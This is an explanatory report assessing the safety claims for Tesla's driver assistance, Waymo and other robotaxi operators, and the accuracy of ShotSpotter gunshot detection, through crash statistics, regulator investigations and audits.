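Highways have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, so the mix of roads affects the comparison. Goodall measured this effect in Tesla's reports from July 2018 to March 2021. On average, the crash rate in Tesla's figures was 43 percent lower with Autopilot than with active safety features alone. But in a separate study, mostly of Teslas, 93 percent of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, compared with 30 percent of manual miles.

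In the study of 3,500 drivers, crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile off the freeway as on it. Freeways account for 93 percent of Autopilot miles and 30 percent of manual miles. If a freeway mile has a risk of 1, the average risk per mile is therefore 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07 with Autopilot and 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71 with manual driving. Road choice alone would make Autopilot's crash rate 37 percent lower. After adjusting for road type, Goodall found that only a 10 percent advantage remained. He also estimated that adjusting for the age of Tesla owners would raise the company's reported crash rates by 11 percent.

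These results depend on a small sample of cars and on Goodall's interpretation of an unclear crash definition, and they are too old to describe today's software. Tesla has since published data that allow a better comparison. Its *Article 39*, which supports the company's application to sell Full Self-Driving in Europe, reports major collisions in North America from January to October 2025. The figures for manual driving cover Teslas with active safety features, and the figures for Full Self-Driving cover only cars with Hardware 4, the company's newer computer.

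| Type of road | Share of miles, Full Self-Driving | Share of miles, manual | Major collisions per million miles, Full Self-Driving | Major collisions per million miles, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Arterial (main through road) | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Urban collector (busy local road) | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 |

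Without any adjustment, Full Self-Driving has a 61 percent lower rate of major collisions than manual driving. Applying its rates to the manual drivers' mix of roads reduces the difference to 48 percent, so road type explains some of it. The remaining difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the data include 382 major collisions with the system on and 12,668 with manual driving. Tesla also put the data through a months-long audit with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, which makes simple counting errors less likely.

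The drives may have differed in other ways. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. If people switch the system off in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, the hardest miles will count as manual. Tesla's definition of the manual group also isn't limited to cars with Hardware 4, so those cars may be older on average. Finally, the figures measure a human and a computer working together, so they cannot show how safe the software would be without a supervisor, which is the relevant question for Tesla's robotaxis.

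### Crashes that Tesla doesn't count or doesn't see

Tesla attributes a collision to Full Self-Driving if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. This is fair to drivers who grab the wheel at the last moment. But if the system makes a mistake and the driver takes over six seconds before the crash, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving.

In 55 crashes that NHTSA examined in its Autopilot investigation, the driver seemed to have switched off the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on. Forty-three of these crashes happened within five seconds of the steering being switched off, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), so a five-second limit could have missed up to 12. NHTSA's 30-second rule catches more, but it also includes crashes that had nothing to do with the system.

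Tesla doesn't learn of every crash, or even every severe one. A car can send its data only if it has a mobile signal and the antenna survives. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that were missing from Tesla's remote data. It also found that Tesla received data mostly for crashes in which an airbag or similar device deployed, and airbags deployed in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes in 2021. The new report covers some milder impacts, but only those that change the car's speed by at least 8 kilometres per hour within 150 milliseconds.

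Crashes missing from the data may hardly change the ratio in a comparison between Teslas, because both groups are missing some. In the comparison with the US average, each missing crash makes Tesla look safer, because only Tesla's count depends on a working antenna.

### Airbag crashes up to September 2026

Motorhead, a newsletter highly critical of Tesla, counted 950 crashes in NHTSA's files for January to September 2026 in which a Tesla was using driver assistance and an airbag deployed. Of these, 536 were on highways, up 160 percent from a year earlier, and 414 were on other roads, up 186 percent. The figures are provisional because they are the newsletter's own tallies rather than official totals.

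The crash rate rose only if drivers used the systems less than 2.6 times as much as a year earlier on highways, and less than 2.9 times as much on other roads. Motorhead writes that crashes grew faster than miles and that Tesla's own reports show the same decline in safety. It also notes that non-highway roads now make up 42 percent of Full Self-Driving miles, up from 36 percent in November 2025. At the crash rates in Tesla's 2025 data, that shift would raise the overall rate by only about 7 percent, so it can't explain a large deterioration. Better reporting could explain more if the fault in Tesla's data kept some 2025 crashes out of the files.

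The growth rates imply about 350 such crashes in the first nine months of 2025. Tesla's own data list 382 major collisions in the first ten months, counting only Hardware 4 cars using Full Self-Driving. NHTSA's number should be clearly higher because it also includes Autopilot, older cars, airbag deployments in other vehicles and a longer period before impact. However, Tesla's total includes Canada and Mexico, as well as crashes in which only a seat-belt tensioner deployed, which may fully explain the discrepancy. Missing reports are another possible explanation. Anyone with access to both sets of records could check by matching individual crashes.

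### What investigators found

NHTSA's Autopilot investigation covered 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly on. The investigators set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not involved or the evidence was unclear. The largest remaining group was 211 crashes in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

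Many of the drivers had time to react. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible, it was at least five seconds. In one fatal crash in Virginia, a car on Autopilot hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across a rural highway. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers' attention on the road. Tesla recalled all cars with the system in December 2023 and changed the software. Teslarati reports that when NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, later crashes and the agency's own early tests led it to open another into whether the software change worked.

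Tesla's claim of a low crash rate and NHTSA's finding of a defect could both be correct, because a system could prevent many ordinary crashes and still cause others by encouraging drivers to stop watching. NHTSA looked for a pattern of avoidable crashes and deliberately did not rely on a simple comparison of rates.

NHTSA has also investigated Full Self-Driving. In October 2024 it began examining about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened a preliminary evaluation of 2.88 million cars, based on 58 reports of traffic violations that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six cases, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025). Tesla did not comment at the time, but it updated the software that week. NHTSA can seek a recall if it finds an unreasonable safety risk.

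In June 2026 NHTSA also began a special investigation of a crash in Katy, Texas, in which a Tesla Model 3 that was reportedly using driver assistance hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The agency has opened nearly 50 such investigations of Tesla crashes since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026).

### California's case over the names

California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of false advertising because the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving suggested that the cars could drive themselves. According to *Tesla Autopilot Was Uniquely Risky—and May Still Be*, Tesla replied that the state had implicitly approved the name Autopilot by not objecting to it for years. An administrative judge found the marketing misleading, and the department adopted that finding in December 2025. In February 2026 it dropped its threat to suspend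 Tesla's licence to sell cars, after the company stopped using the name Autopilot in its California marketing.

The case was about what buyers would understand, so its outcome is not evidence for or against Tesla's crash figures. But NHTSA's investigators had raised a safety concern about the name, warning that "Autopilot" could lead drivers to trust the system too much. They noted that other carmakers generally use more modest words such as "assist".

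### Do other makers' systems prevent crashes?

NHTSA compared Autopilot with other companies' systems and called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with few limits on where the system could be used. When drivers tried to steer, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, while the other systems NHTSA tested let them steer and then resumed by themselves. The comparison covered the systems' designs, so it doesn't show that the other cars crashed less.

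In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported on crashes and insurance claims for Nissan and BMW cars. They found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those already prevented by features such as automatic emergency braking. The Nissan and BMW automation systems were older and simpler than Full Self-Driving, so the result does not refute Tesla's claim, but it does mean that automated steering can't be assumed to make cars safer.

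### What data would settle the dispute

Tesla has enough miles, but outsiders need more detail about them. The company could publish major collisions and mileage for each software version, broken down by road type, weather, time of day and car model. It would need to do the same for manual driving in the same models, and preferably for the same drivers. Tesla says it can't currently break down its whole fleet's data by weather or time of day, although it did so for its test drives on fixed routes in Europe.

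Even those figures would still have the problem that drivers choose when to use the system and when to take over. Comparing all the miles driven by cars with and without access to Full Self-Driving would avoid this, because every crash would count whether or not the system was on. Insurers could make this comparison if Tesla told them which cars had access. The strongest version would be a trial in which Tesla offered free access to randomly chosen owners and an outsider compared their crashes with those of owners who had to wait.

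The simplest improvement would be for NHTSA to require other carmakers to report how many miles are driven each month with each system on, by road type and software version. Companies that receive poor data from their cars remotely would still miss crashes, so NHTSA would also have to match their reports with police records.

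## Do driverless taxis have the safety record their operators claim?

Driverless taxis have no supervising driver, so their crash rate measures the system alone. Waymo publishes its mileage, and the evidence supports its claim to have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But its cars have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, a failure that rarely appears in crash statistics. Other operators publish too little data for a similar test.

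### What Waymo claims

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety page, Waymo compares their crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It counts every crash, whoever was at fault. The page gives the differences and percentages, from which both totals follow:

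| Most serious result of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |

Waymo also reports 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 86 percent fewer that injured cyclists and 82 percent fewer that injured motorcyclists.

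Chance cannot explain differences this large. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for three serious crashes runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 would be 85 percent below the figure for human drivers.

In a post on September 24, 2026, Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and wrote that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. This number is an estimate, equal to the 1,024 injury crashes expected with human drivers minus Waymo's 183. It assumes that each crash would have injured at least one person, and it is only as reliable as the benchmark for human drivers.

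### How Waymo calculates the human benchmark

Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and total mileage in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, because its own freeway mileage is still too small to compare. It gives more weight to the human crash rate in the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts usually have more crashes per mile than quiet ones.

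The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers collide, the human total goes up by two, but if a Waymo car hits a human driver's car, Waymo's total goes up by one. Comparing Waymo's crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate would make Waymo look worse than it is. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

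The adjustment that makes the most difference accounts for injury crashes that human drivers never report to the police. NHTSA estimates that these are 32 percent of the total, so Waymo in effect divides the police figure by 0.68. Without this adjustment, the human total would be about 696 instead of 1,024. Waymo's reduction would fall from 82 to 74 percent, and the number of crashes avoided would fall from 841 to about 510.

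Some adjustment for underreporting is reasonable, because Waymo has to report any crash in which someone alleges an injury. But Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ between cities and that a national estimate may not fit the cities where it operates. "At least 841" is too confident, because the number depends heavily on this estimate. The benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments are not adjusted for underreporting, so those comparisons are more likely to understate Waymo's advantage.

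Waymo's crash count excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car and those in which its car was legally parked. Police data on human drivers exclude the same kinds of crashes. For example, if a car causes two other vehicles to collide without touching either, the crash does not count against that car, whether a person or Waymo's software was driving.

Waymo does not adjust its comparison for the time of day, and none of its five areas gets much snow. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars, so the comparison can show whether Waymo's cars crash less than the traffic around them, but not whether they are safer than a sober, attentive person driving a new car.

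The results also combine many software versions. Waymo argues that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that recent versions dominate the total because most of the miles are recent. The comparison does not yet cover Waymo's newest cities, including Houston, Dallas and Nashville, or its newest vehicle, a Hyundai still being tested with a specialist on board in July 2026.

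### Studies by Waymo and its partners

Waymo's own researchers wrote the main peer-reviewed studies behind its method. They found that over the first 7.1 million driverless miles, its cars had 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The injury result has hardly changed as the mileage has grown almost fortyfold, so early luck does not explain it.

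*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

The latest data show the same pattern. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, and 88 rear-end crashes, compared with 169. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of the human total, even though Waymo has fewer of them per mile. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares driverless and human crashes, explains that when the rate of one type of crash falls by more than the average, the other types become a larger share of the total, even if they are also less frequent than before.

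The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability insurance claims for Waymo's cars with those for human drivers. Three of the first study's six authors worked for Waymo and the other three for Swiss Re. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76 percent fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. By the rule of three, zero injury claims over that distance is still compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.8 per million miles.

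A second study covered 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than the whole driving population. The reductions were 86 and 90 percent compared with recent human-driven cars that have modern safety features, so newer vehicles explain little of Waymo's advantage.

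Liability claims data mainly reflect harm for which Waymo may be responsible, while crash data also include harm that other drivers cause. For example, if another driver runs into the back of a Waymo car, the claim will normally go to that driver's insurer.

### What outsiders can check

Waymo publishes its mileage by area, the identification number of each crash report, its classification of each crash and the map data behind the benchmark. A researcher can match the crashes with NHTSA's public files, repeat the calculation and try other assumptions. The insurance claims are harder to check, because insurers keep them private.

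Outsiders cannot measure the mileage or find a crash that Waymo failed to report. Waymo has a strong reason to report crashes, because NHTSA can punish omissions and the other people in a serious crash can contact the police. Missing reports are unlikely to account for an 82 percent difference, but some minor injuries could go unreported.

The best independent test comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. Its researchers used Waymo's mileage but decided themselves which crashes to count. They took the reports that all operators had sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and events that were not crashes. They judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22 percent of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Of those, 64 involved Waymo's cars, over about 50 million driverless miles.

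The result was 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers had in the same cities, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Chance alone could plausibly put the reduction anywhere from 59 to 75 percent. For crashes with injuries, IIHS found a reduction of 81 percent, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The two sets of results are further apart in some cities:

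| City | Waymo: injury crashes | IIHS: police-reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |

The Austin result in the IIHS study comes from a small sample, since Waymo had only just started there. The gap in San Francisco is harder to dismiss. The columns measure different things, and Waymo could be much better at avoiding injuries than at avoiding minor damage. Human drivers don't report about half of their crashes. If they report even fewer in San Francisco, the IIHS study's human rate for the city would be too low. Waymo's benchmark might also be too high, because it gives extra weight to the city's most crash-prone districts.

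San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes expected with human drivers. Removing it from Waymo's data reduces the overall difference from 82 to 73 percent, so Waymo's claim of a large reduction in injuries doesn't depend on that city.

IIHS could not do the same calculation for any other company because only Waymo disclosed how far its cars had driven without a human driver. IIHS president David Harkey said the current system of data collection "isn't good enough" to continuously monitor a large expansion.

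### Are Waymo's cars less likely to kill people?

Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to support a conclusion about deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Waymo has driven slightly less than that, so even a record with no deaths would be only borderline evidence. Their figure is also based on the national death rate, which is a rough guide to the rate on city streets.

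Waymo also says that it has driven too few miles to publish a separate comparison for deaths. It counts fatal crashes in its category for serious injury or death, which contains only three crashes, so at most three were fatal. That number could rise, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report. The results don't show whether the fleet kills far fewer people than human drivers do or is no better.

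Waymo has tried to fill the gap with simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are a reason to expect fewer deaths, but they are weaker evidence than a road record because Waymo ran the simulation itself and tested only crashes that people had caused, which would miss fatal mistakes that only a computer would make.

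### The school bus recall

US drivers must normally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus while children were getting off.

On December 10, 2025, Waymo filed a software recall. It covered 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). The fault could make a car pass a school bus after slowing down or stopping for it (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo told NHTSA it had finished updating all the affected cars on November 17, more than three weeks before filing the recall.

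The incidents continued, and on November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall has solved the problem, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) reports NHTSA's statement that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025. The query covers almost three-quarters of Waymo's fleet, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

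Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" in how its cars behave around school buses and had "received no citations since March". That may be true, but a car can break the law without getting a ticket. Schools are also closed for much of the summer, so the company's cars would have met few school buses for part of that time.

The regulator's statement shows that the update did not eliminate the problem, but not whether it made the problem rarer. Most of the incidents could have come after the update because that period was longer, the fleet was growing and more people were watching for violations. To calculate a rate, NHTSA would need to know how many times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus before and after the update. NHTSA has also kept the total number of incidents confidential.

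Local records give only a minimum count of violations. The Austin school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools documented six, while NHTSA's summary lists eight traffic citations from Austin. The Austin figures may differ because the district counted violations and NHTSA counted tickets.

In one of the Austin incidents, a Waymo car stopped behind a school bus, received help from a human operator in Michigan, and then drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Waymo's remote staff advise the car rather than drive it. If the operator's advice was wrong, a software update alone may not prevent a repeat.

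Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions in these incidents, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Even hundreds of illegal passes without a collision would not change Waymo's figure of 82 percent fewer injury crashes, although each one could have killed a child. As with Tesla's Autopilot, a low crash rate can coexist with a recurring defect. The Standing General Order covers crashes, so it doesn't require companies to report near misses like these. The evidence came from a bystander's video and from school districts that kept their own records.

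### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxis use a modified version of Full Self-Driving. The service began in 2025 with an employee in the front seat as a safety monitor, and Tesla started to remove the monitors on January 22, 2026.

Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 43 robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's files from July 2025 to September 2026. Nineteen happened with a safety monitor in the car, including two that injured someone. The newsletter gives no mileage for these cars, so their crash rate can't be calculated from its figures. The other 24 happened without a monitor, over nearly 2 million miles by the newsletter's estimate.

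The crash rate is about 12 per million miles, with an exact 95 percent interval of 7.7 to 17.9. The true rate would be slightly higher because the cars drove a little under 2 million miles. The newsletter gives no source for the mileage, which seriously weakens the calculation. If the cars had driven 3 million miles, the rate would be 8 per million.

Tesla's crash rate cannot be compared with Waymo's headline rate of 0.67 per million miles, because Waymo's rate counts only crashes with a reported injury, while Tesla's includes crashes with minor damage. At least one of Tesla's driverless crashes put someone in hospital. If that was the only one with an injury, Tesla's injury crash rate would be about 0.5 per million miles, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 2.8. Tesla's driverless cars have not driven far enough to show whether they injure people more or less often than Waymo's.

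Counting all reported crashes on both sides makes the comparison fairer, but it still has problems. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US companies together reported about 5.4 crashes per million automated miles in 2025. Waymo accounts for most of those miles. Tesla's rate is more than twice as high, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. However, the cars drive in different places and have different amounts of experience. NHTSA also raised the threshold for reporting minor damage in June 2025, so some crashes in the industry's total might not have to be reported today.

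Waymo's early crash rate is a better comparison for Tesla because it comes from a similar stage of deployment. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, found that Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million miles in roughly its first million driverless miles in San Francisco. With so few crashes, the uncertainty interval runs from about 8 to 23, so Tesla's rate of 12 is not clearly better or worse. San Francisco is a difficult city to drive in, and the older reporting rules counted more minor crashes, both of which would have raised Waymo's rate. Tesla's record so far doesn't show that its system is unsafe, but it also doesn't support a claim that the system is as safe as Waymo's is now.

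Driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. Motorhead writes that crashes grew faster than mileage, but it publishes no monthly mileage, so readers cannot check this.

Tesla had NHTSA withhold the written descriptions of crashes in its early robotaxi reports. The descriptions that are now public show that in five crashes, a Tesla employee was driving the car remotely when it hit something. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the employee took over. Two of the five reports did not mark a remote operator in the field for that information, so only the written description showed that a person was driving.

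Tesla reported its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five crashes, so a reader who relied on the coded fields would have blamed the software for mistakes a person made. But in at least four of the cases, a person was driving only because the software had needed help. Removing these crashes from the total would make the service look safer than it is for passengers.

Waymo and Zoox, another operator of driverless taxis, have together filed more than 2,700 crash reports since 2021. According to Motorhead, none describes a remote operator driving when the crash happened. That is good evidence that the companies work differently, but the Austin school bus incident shows that Waymo's cars still rely on people.

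For outsiders to test its safety record, Tesla would have to publish its driverless mileage by city and month, report remotely driven miles separately, and make its crash descriptions public. Waymo already does most of this.

### Avride's recall

Avride develops self-driving cars and works with the ride-hailing company Uber. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes involving its cars in Dallas and Austin. Each car had a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The Machine Record, an online register of AI incidents, lists cars that changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to stop for slow traffic and hit objects that partly blocked the road. One crash caused a minor injury. NHTSA said the cars' behaviour might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

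Avride replied that its incidents per mile had steadily fallen. It has not published its mileage, so nobody outside the company can check this. In August it recalled 223 vehicles because their software could change lanes or merge without keeping a safe distance.

### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival until its collapse. Chen and Shladover found that its driverless cars in San Francisco had 58.6 crashes per million miles in a pilot service and 63.9 after full deployment, about four times Waymo's rate in the same city. Both figures were above the human benchmark. Cruise had driven only about three-quarters of a million driverless miles, but the gap was too large to be due to chance.

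On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. A human driver had started the crash, and the first impact may have been hard to avoid, but the dragging was the most important fact for a safety regulator because it happened when the automated system moved the car again. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a crash.

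In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The missing detail about the dragging would not have changed Cruise's crash rate, because the event was one injury crash either way, but it would have changed what investigators learned. Comparisons such as the IIHS study depend on operators to report how many crashes they had, but finding a defect also requires a full and honest account of each crash. In this case, regulators could compare the company's account with video from the car.

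### Why California's disengagement counts were a poor measure

Before driverless services had enough miles for crash comparisons, journalists often ranked companies by their disengagements in California. A disengagement occurs when a test car's system gives up control or its test driver takes over for safety. Companies that tested cars in the state had to report their disengagements and test mileage every year.

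The rate at which test drivers take over from the software depends on the roads and the drivers' caution as well as the software's reliability. Suppose one company tests in busy city streets and tells its drivers to take over whenever they have any doubt, which happens once every 1,000 miles. Another company tests on quiet suburban roads and tells its drivers to wait until a crash seems likely, which happens once every 20,000 miles. The second company appears to be 20 times better, but its cars may be more dangerous. A company could improve its ranking simply by choosing easier roads or asking its drivers to intervene less.

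Lin and colleagues point out that disengagement reports count interventions during testing, so the reports do not measure the comparative risk of the finished service. The reports also stop being useful once there is no test driver to take over, which is when the public most needs evidence.

In April 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing these counts with reports of more specific events, including system failures, hard braking and cars getting stuck. These events are more common than injuries, so they could reveal a problem after far fewer miles. They are also harder to influence through instructions to a test driver. But a car may brake hard because its software is poor or because a child has run into the road, so a company's count still needs to be compared with its mileage on similar streets.

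## How accurate are police detection and identification tools on the street?

Police forces buy AI tools that listen for gunshots, read number plates, look for hidden weapons and recognise faces, but they rarely have to report the tools' errors. According to Wired's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling*, San Jose, California, appeared to be the only US city that made its police disclose accuracy data for a gunshot detector. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) identifies only one place, Oak Park, Illinois, that published regular reports of plate reader errors, and it has since ended its contract. Outsiders therefore depend on city audits, records requests, lawsuits and journalists.

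### What ShotSpotter's 97 percent counts

ShotSpotter, made by the company SoundThinking, is a network of outdoor microphones. Software picks out bangs that could be gunfire and locates their source, partly by comparing when the sound reached different sensors. A SoundThinking employee then listens to the recording and decides, usually within a minute, whether to alert the police. The company claims the system is 97 percent accurate and has a false positive rate of 0.5 percent.

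Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which SoundThinking commissioned, supports both figures. For 2022, Edgeworth calculated an accuracy of 97.63 percent over 270,367 alerts and a false-alert rate of 0.36 percent, or about 970 alerts. Because the false-alert rate is a share of all alerts, it implies a positive predictive value of 99.6 percent, which would be extraordinary for a system that has to tell gunshots from fireworks.

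The figure is so high because SoundThinking counts an alert as correct unless a customer reports a possible mistake and the company reviews it and agrees. If officers find an empty street and nobody reports it, the alert still counts as correct.

Edgeworth checked whether careless reporting by some customers could have distorted the result. It raised the lowest levels of reporting to that of the customer at the 10th percentile and assumed that every added report would be a real error. Accuracy fell by less than 1 percent. But this check only compares customers with one another. If officers everywhere usually cannot tell a false alert from a real shot that left no trace, even the most diligent customer will report few errors, and the check will not reveal the problem.

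### What officers found when they arrived

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examines what police found after 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1 percent. The share rises to 10.9 percent if the 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome are excluded.

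The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in June 2024, found that police had confirmed between 8 and 20 percent of alerts as shootings in the months it sampled. An alert counted as confirmed if there was a victim, a witness, a weapon, a casing, a video, an arrest at the scene or a 911 call reporting a shooting. The audit gives the most detail for June 2023:

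| Outcome of alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded, for example firecrackers | 47 | 5% |

SoundThinking (2024) replied in a letter to the comptroller that "the absence of evidence of a shooting isn’t evidence of absence". Shooters may pick up the casings, fire from inside a car or use a revolver, which does not eject casings. Victims leave, witnesses refuse to talk, and cameras point the wrong way. The company attached recordings of unconfirmed alerts and wrote that even an untrained listener could recognise gunfire in them. New York's police also rejected judging the system by confirmed shootings.

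SoundThinking is right that an unconfirmed alert may still be correct. Its recordings show that some unconfirmed alerts were, but the company chose the examples, so they cannot show how many. It also argues in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire, but that argument is circular when the question is whether the alerts are correct.

The 47 unfounded alerts are stronger evidence of error than the unconfirmed ones, because police concluded that there had been no shooting. Even if every unconfirmed alert was a real gunshot, 5 percent of that month's alerts were false, ten times the share SoundThinking claims. Allowing for chance, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.7 to 6.6 percent. One month of data from one city can't refute an average for all customers, and officers can be wrong too. But the result suggests that the company's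 count omits many known errors.

### A contract that rewards extra alerts

New York's contract required ShotSpotter to detect and locate 90 percent of ordinary outdoor gunfire. The police measured this by dividing the number of alerts by the sum of alerts and shootings the system missed or wrongly dismissed. The formula counts every alert as correct, so a false alert raises the score.

In Manhattan in February 2022, ShotSpotter issued 105 alerts and missed 30 known shootings. Its score was 78 percent, calculated by dividing the number of alerts by the total of alerts and missed shootings. Because false alerts count toward the score, another 165 alerts for noises such as slammed doors and fireworks would have raised it to the 90 percent target, even with the same 30 shootings missed.

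The formula also counts every alert, confirmed or not, but counts a missed shooting only if police have confirmed it. In 2022, Manhattan had 1,518 alerts and 213 missed or dismissed shootings, which gives a score of 88 percent. If police confirmed 20 percent of those alerts, the highest rate in the comptroller's sample, the system caught 304 of 517 confirmed shootings, or 59 percent. At the lowest rate, 8 percent, it caught 36 percent. These are rough estimates because the sampled rates cover the whole city and mostly come from 2023. ShotSpotter performed worst in Manhattan, which the company blamed on the borough's noise and dense buildings.

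### The number that would settle the dispute

The two sides disagree about one unknown quantity, which is how often a real gunshot leaves something that police would accept as confirmation. If confirmations are reliable, then:

share of alerts that are real = share of alerts confirmed / chance that a real shot is confirmed

Thirteen percent of alerts were confirmed, so SoundThinking's accuracy claim can be true only if about 13 percent of real shots leave evidence that would confirm them. If 26 percent do, half the alerts are false.

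According to SoundThinking's letter, 75 to 80 percent of New York shootings are never reported to 911, so people report 20 to 25 percent. In June 2023, 89 of the confirmed shootings had a matching 911 call. If those 89 were 20 to 25 percent of the real shootings behind the alerts, there were roughly 356 to 445 real shootings, or 38 to 47 percent of all alerts. That accuracy rate would be far below what the company claims but far above what its critics suggest.

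The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The 911 figure dates from 2018, and police may have failed to match some calls to alerts. A more basic problem is that researchers often estimate unreported gunfire from ShotSpotter's own alerts, as in the Brookings Institution study that Edgeworth cites for its figure of 88 percent. False alerts produce few calls about gunfire, so counting them as shootings makes the share that people report look smaller than it is.

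A city could replace this guesswork with a field test. Investigators who work for neither the police nor the company would take a random sample of alerts, search each site again in daylight, collect nearby video and question neighbours. They would do the same at places where video had already confirmed gunfire. The searches at these confirmed sites would show how often a real shot leaves evidence, and the formula would then give the share of alerts that are real.

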